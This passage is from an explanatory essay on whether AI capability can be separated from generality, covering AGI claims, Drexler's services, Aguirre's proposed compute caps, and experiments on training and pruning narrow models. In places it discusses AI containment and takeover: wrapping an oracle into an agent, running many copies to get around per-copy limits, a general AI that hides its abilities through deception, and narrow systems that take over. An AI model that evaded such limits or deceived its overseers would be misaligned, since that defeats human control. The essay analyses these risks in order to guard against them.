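Another philosopher, Daniel Story, found an inconsistency in the commentary. It defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but accuses its critics of human-centred bias when they point out that humans can control a body. Limiting the claim to tasks someone could do through a screen would avoid this. Current models would still be very broad by that standard, but the claim would be less dramatic.

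The commentary is least convincing about learning. Critics say that models need vastly more data than children do. Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. The two are equally capable at chess, but the critics' objection was about models' ability to learn. If both players now had to learn Go, most people would bet on the one who had needed only a year.

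Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a related point in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that "artificial general intelligence" originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that people who claim success have weakened it to mean high benchmark scores. The history is more mixed, since Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition was mainly about replacing people in a wide range of work. They are still right to ask for evidence from new situations, and Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 has since provided some. Supporters of the commentary can reasonably say that this result answers the objection better than their own chess example did.

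The claims made in September 2026 were less careful. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, so their statements can't be checked.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the question of whether general intelligence has arrived is badly posed, because minds don't advance along a single line. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, but another equally reasonable one would give a very different number.

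They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar" intelligence and AI's pattern "strange". A strange intelligence may outdo experts at one task and then make a mistake that almost no person would. In their view, such a mistake doesn't show a general lack of intelligence, any more than an optical illusion shows that people can't see. For example, a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give an absurd answer. They cite experiments that found the classifiers were responding consistently to image features that people couldn't see. The same caution applies to success, so a high IQ score wouldn't show that an AI system had the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

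They also draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns against expecting AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman. A system might be far ahead of people in many areas while lagging in a few, and anyone waiting for it to catch up in those few could be taken by surprise.

The best reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that comparing models doesn't always require weighting their abilities. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and his co-authors measured, so it comes out ahead however those abilities are weighted. The correlations between benchmarks also make the choice of weights less important than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, so most reasonable weightings would put language models in a similar order.

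But this works only for comparing language models with each other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is much stronger when a model is compared with a person, because each is better at some things and the answer depends on how much weight each ability gets. The argument is also a warning for anyone who has to rely on these systems. People can allow for an optical illusion because it affects nearly everyone in the same way, but a model's strange mistakes are hard to anticipate, even if they reveal little about its overall ability.

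### Must a general learner have a live stream of experience?

On another view, language models are intelligent but not general. They acquired their skills from a fixed collection of text and images and then stopped learning, whereas an animal keeps learning from a constant stream of sights, sounds and smells, and what it learns changes how it behaves later. On this view, a language model is like AlphaGo, except that its domain is human writing instead of Go.

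This view understates how much larger that domain is. Writing covers nearly everything people do, so a model that has mastered much of it is very broad, whatever its faults as a learner. The view is more plausible if "general" refers only to general-purpose learning.

Even then, whether a system has a live stream of experience is the wrong test. In ARC-AGI-3, language models get a thin stream from the screens that follow their moves, and the best models learn from it. A stream also doesn't guarantee good learning, since MC-AIXI-CTW had one and learned even tic-tac-toe very slowly.

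Imagine a robot that has a live stream from excellent cameras and microphones, but whose weights never change and which keeps no records. A machine that only receives text, but gets steadily better at its job and still has those skills a year later, would be the better general-purpose learner.

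## Could an advanced AI be kept narrow, or kept general but weak?

Safety researchers care whether developers can separate capability from generality because doing so would make two fairly safe kinds of advanced AI possible. One is a specialist, such as a program that designs antibiotics better than any chemist but cannot write an email. The other is a versatile assistant that can book a train, fix a spreadsheet and learn its way around a new office, but could not break into a bank's computers even if someone told it to.

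AlphaFold and MC-AIXI-CTW show that strong specialists and weak generalists can exist. It is less clear whether such systems would stay narrow or weak while companies compete to make AI more useful.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler objected to the usual picture of a superintelligent AI as a single mind pursuing its goals. He expected AI to develop as a collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating documents. In *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a future Google Translate that handles puns in hundreds of languages better than any human translator. It would still be a translation app, with no wish to take over the world or even to get better at translating.

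New jobs come up all the time, so the collection needs a way to grow. Suppose a hospital buys a new type of scanner and no existing service can read its images. The hospital could use a service that creates other services, which might train a network on labelled scans or connect two existing services. No single service has to be general, but the collection could in time do any task that someone asks for. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, Drexler (2019) says that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

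In this scheme, the process that makes the services is general, just as DeepMind's training method could produce expert players of several games although each trained copy of AlphaZero played only one. People can test each service before they use it and decide which ones to ask for, but somebody may ask for the wrong thing. For example, a person who wants to get rich might prefer a single unsupervised agent that earns money by any means to a catalogue of limited services. Drexler acknowledges the danger in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, where he wrote that in a world of AI services, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

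The proposal has had mixed success as a forecast. Developers do connect AI models to search engines and other software, but the models themselves are broad. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) points out that the best models at mathematics and coding also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking.

### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) adds a third property, autonomy, which is how far a system acts without human direction. His "generality" covers both breadth and adaptability, and his "intelligence" is close to capability. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are high in all three, as people are.

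Developers could still build systems that lack at least one of the properties. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. A personal assistant might be autonomous and general but weak. An "oracle" that answers hard questions on any subject is general and capable but takes no action. Aguirre thinks systems with two of the properties would need careful management, and those with only one, such as AlphaGo or a bot that bids in auctions, would need less.

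He wants the law to discourage developers from building systems with the full combination. They would be liable for any harm such a system did, even if they had not been careless, and in some cases they could face criminal charges. They could avoid this stricter liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could reliably control it.

Governments would also cap the computation that goes into an AI system, initially at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total and 10²⁰ per second in use. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and AlphaFold a hundred-thousandth of that. The total cap is 50 times GPT-4's figure and about 5 million times AlphaFold's, so it would hardly affect narrow systems. It would also allow some very powerful general ones, and Aguirre intends it mainly to prevent superintelligence.

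Better methods would gradually weaken the cap. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of general AI, developers could in five years use 10²⁵ operations to do what now takes 10²⁷.

Aguirre admits in a footnote that the three properties are hard to keep apart, because pushing one of them very far tends to raise the others. He particularly doubts that anyone can build a very general and capable system that would be hard to make autonomous. For example, a short program could make an agent out of an oracle by asking it for the first step of a plan, carrying out that step, reporting the result and asking for the next.

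One remedy he mentions is to train systems that are bad at planning far ahead. This fits the world-model theorem, under which an agent that cares only about the next step can know little about its world. But such a system would be of little use for long projects.

### Limiting a general system's resources

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) suggest that developers might make general systems safer by limiting their resources. With less memory or computation, a fully general agent would reach its limit at a lower level of difficulty but could still handle every kind of easy task.

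A limit on capability protects people only if the agent fails at everything above the limit. Suppose tasks run from difficulty 0 to 10, and those above 8 are dangerous, such as breaking into a power company's network. The journeyman is harmless because it solves every task up to 5 and none above. The coin-tosser also has a capability of 5, but it succeeds at half of the dangerous tasks. A limit on capability is therefore safest for agents that are general in Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' sense. It is much less reassuring for jagged systems, which may succeed at a dangerous task while failing at an easy one.

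Running many copies of an AI can also get around a limit on each copy. An assistant that succeeds at a hard task once in 100 attempts looks weak, but if 500 copies try independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. This helps an attacker most when success is easy to recognise, as when a password opens an account. Aguirre's cap on speed would count connected networks as one system. He also describes chips that can exchange data only with approved chips, which would limit how many could work together.

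### Training on one skill alone

The most direct way to make a narrow system is to train it on only one subject. Michaud and colleagues used an artificial puzzle to study when this works.

Each example in the puzzle contains 64 binary digits. For each of four basic skills, only four of the digits matter, and the network has to learn which. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those digits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. The digits 1, 0, 1, 1 include three 1s, so the answer is 1. A combined skill applies the same rule to all 16 relevant digits together. Extra digits at the start indicate which skill the network should use.

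The combined skill is very hard to learn directly because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, and partial knowledge doesn't help. Someone who knew 15 of the 16 positions would still be right only half the time. A basic skill depends on only four positions, which can be chosen in 635,376 ways. A network that has all four basic skills can get the combined answer by checking whether an odd number of them give 1.

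Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the five skills, and 27 of them learned the combined skill, typically within 200 million examples. They trained another 40 on the combined skill alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. Only a fifth of the mixture was combined examples, so the successful networks typically needed at most 40 million of those, a fiftieth of the number seen by the networks trained on the combined skill alone.

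Those successful networks had two layers of artificial neurons between input and output. With only one layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the combined skill, and they took much longer. This fits Michaud and colleagues' explanation that the first layer works out the basic answers and the second combines them.

If real subjects have a similar structure, a strong specialist may need broader training than its job suggests. But the experiment shows only that it needs the right prerequisites. A system that designs drugs may have to learn chemistry, but that doesn't mean it has to learn how to persuade a bank clerk to hand over money.

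It is also unclear how many real tasks are like the puzzle, which Michaud and colleagues themselves call contrived. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad range of text. But Aguirre says a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough to be safe, even though driving looks like a narrow task.

### Cutting down a broad model

A developer could instead train a broad model and then remove what a specialist doesn't need. One method is pruning, which deletes parts of a network, such as individual neurons. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two separate combined skills. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first skill, hoping to remove the second.

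The two skills often shared neurons. Even after the researchers deleted as much of the network as they could without losing the first skill, a little training could often restore some of the second. The skills were more entangled in some networks than in others, even though the networks had the same design and learned the same tasks.

In this small case, extra training with a penalty solved the problem. For each neuron, the penalty squares the connected weights, adds them and takes the square root. Training pushes down the total over all neurons, so the weights of neurons that contribute little to the wanted skill tend to shrink to zero. Afterwards, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill, however few neurons they deleted.

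They also compared pruning with two other ways of making a small specialist: training a small network from scratch, and distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one's outputs. The first task was to recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning a large network needed fewer examples than the other methods to produce a specialist of a given size. It was also the only method to reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

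Pruning also did best when the researchers cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to predict Python code. But this comparison leaves out the computation used to train the original model. The result therefore helps a developer who already has a general model, but doesn't show how to make a strong specialist without one.

It also does not show that the pruned models were narrow. After some retraining, models pruned at random did about as well as models that had lost the parts that seemed least useful for Python, so there was apparently no separate set of "Python neurons" to keep. Michaud and colleagues did not test what the pruned models could still do outside Python, so the method may have made them smaller without making them much narrower.

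Developers could filter unwanted knowledge out of the training data instead of having to find it in a finished network. In the puzzle, though, the networks that saw only combined examples had, in effect, a training set with the basic skills filtered out, and they never learned the combined skill. Filtering out a subject is therefore likely to do little harm unless a model needs that subject to learn something useful. Virology, for instance, is part of designing both vaccines and biological weapons.

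Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow AI depend on why today's models are so broad. If a model is a large collection of specialised skills, developers should be able to transfer the few skills a specialist needs into a smaller network. If its breadth comes from a single general algorithm, it may be much harder to make a specialist as strong as the general model. These possibilities resemble the "contingent" and "deep" worlds that Epoch AI described, and test scores do not yet show which world we are in.

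### Why the separation may not last

Even if developers learned to make good specialised systems, broad ones would still have advantages, because hard problems often involve several fields. Developing a drug takes chemistry, but also knowledge of side effects, manufacturing costs and whether patients will take a large pill twice a day. Aguirre would give specialised tools to human experts and let them handle the rest, since there are already plenty of nuclear physicists and medical researchers. He accepts that some cures would then take longer.

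A general learner can also fill gaps that its developer left on purpose. Suppose a company removes everything about locks from an assistant that learns well from its input. A user could paste in a locksmith's manual, or the assistant might find one online. Removing the knowledge narrows what the assistant can do at first, but it can still learn, so the gap lasts only until it gets the information.

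Companies also have a financial reason to build general systems. As Aguirre points out, a company with a general system can try every industry at once instead of choosing one. He values the world's annual economic output at $100 trillion, and thinks companies hope to capture a significant fraction of it by automating human labour. Large models are expensive to run, though, and companies already distil smaller, more specialised ones from them. But a company can sell the smaller models while it keeps developing the general one.

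Ruthenis's view that a mind is either general or not suggests that a system is unlikely to be stable while general but weak. A critic asked why developers couldn't increase an AI's resources very slowly and recognise a general mind when it was only slightly better than people. Ruthenis thought this could work in principle, but that even such a mind might be able to kill everyone and would probably be good at deception. He would want to catch it at or below the level of an average person, but its behaviour at that level would be unlikely to reveal that it was general.

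One test they discussed was to have an AI learn everything known up to a certain date and then try to make the discoveries of the following years. Ruthenis thought it would be hard to choose the right period. An AI that had read everything might succeed over a short period by combining existing ideas from distant fields. To match 80 years of discoveries, it would need to be a scientific genius, but he considers most people general even though they are not geniuses.

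The critic suggested leaving a whole field out of the training data, such as the study of how hard problems are for computers. Testers would then give the AI the questions that originally led to the field and see whether it could reinvent the field. The experiment would be useful even if generality comes in degrees, because it would show how well a system can recover what its developers left out.

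### Scaling up an artificial mouse

The proponent of the July 2022 thesis has another reason to doubt that general AI would stay weak. A mouse's brain seems to work in much the same way as a human's but is far smaller. If so, a mouse is general and only lacks capability, like a small language model with the same design as a large one. Anyone who built an artificial mouse mind would then have most of what they needed to build an artificial human one, and could probably match or exceed a human mind by making it bigger.

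This argument assumes that brains differ mainly in size. Language models give that assumption some support, since developers have made them much more capable partly by enlarging similar designs. But MC-AIXI-CTW was also a general learner, and more memory alone would not have made it powerful, because it would have needed far more practice to fill that memory. An artificial mouse might have a similar limitation that nobody would discover until they enlarged it.

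The clearest evidence against the argument would be an artificial mouse that gained little capability from being made 100 times larger. The argument would also be weaker if neuroscientists found that language or long-term planning depends on brain circuits that mice lack altogether. Elephants show that a bigger brain than ours isn't enough for human-level capability, although a defender of the argument could reply that much of an elephant's brain helps to control its large body.

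If people owe most of their lead over apes to what they learn from one another, a mouse mind enlarged to human size might do little better than an ape until somebody taught it. This need for teaching might delay an AI only briefly, since it could learn from everything people have written.

The proponent also expects a mouse-like AI to keep improving past human level because animals learn by predicting what they will sense. Those sensations come directly from the physical world, whereas the text that trains language models comes from people. So the proponent thinks language models gain less and less from this training once they write as well as the people they imitate. But developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. That training can reward solutions better than any in the text, so the writers' ability need not limit the models.

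If the argument about mice is right, it would be hard to keep a general AI weak. The main protection would be limits on computation, which anyone with the design and enough chips could get around.

### Danger without general intelligence

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong questions whether dangerous systems have to be general. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), he points out that AI researchers had hoped for general intelligence since the 1950s but had mostly succeeded with narrow programs. Language models have since weakened this argument, but he also offers a simple model that doesn't depend on it.

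Armstrong supposes that there are three kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100, and that a system's power is their product. He then imagines three systems that take equal effort to build:

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The social specialist is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores favours balanced systems. Armstrong also supposes that specialists may be hard to combine. Combining the social specialist with an equally strong spatial specialist might produce scores of only 21, 21 and 5. That system would have a power of 2,205, less than either specialist alone, whereas a perfect combination would have 50,000. He concludes that the most dangerous AI might have the bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in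 one area.

The conclusion assumes that the two systems take equal effort to build. If every point took the same effort, the specialist would need 110 points and the balanced system only 30, and a balanced system with 110 points would have a power of about 49,000. Armstrong suggests that high social intelligence might be easy to build by itself but hard to combine with other abilities, or that an AI might improve itself more easily in a narrow domain. Either is possible, but the model gives no reason to think either is likely.

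One commenter replied that people specialise successfully in subjects such as chemical engineering, even though evolution never produced a specialist in them. This suggests that building a general mind and letting it specialise can work very well. Another commenter pointed out that a narrow system has only one way to take over a society, while a general one can search for others. Armstrong still thought general intelligence deserved the most worry.

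A narrow system's user can also supply the generality it lacks. Another commenter observed that a narrow tool combined with a person is the kind of mostly specialised intelligence that Armstrong describes. A program that only designs viruses makes no plans, but a terrorist could plan the attack, buy the equipment and decide where to release the virus. Aguirre partly allows for this, since he would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive.
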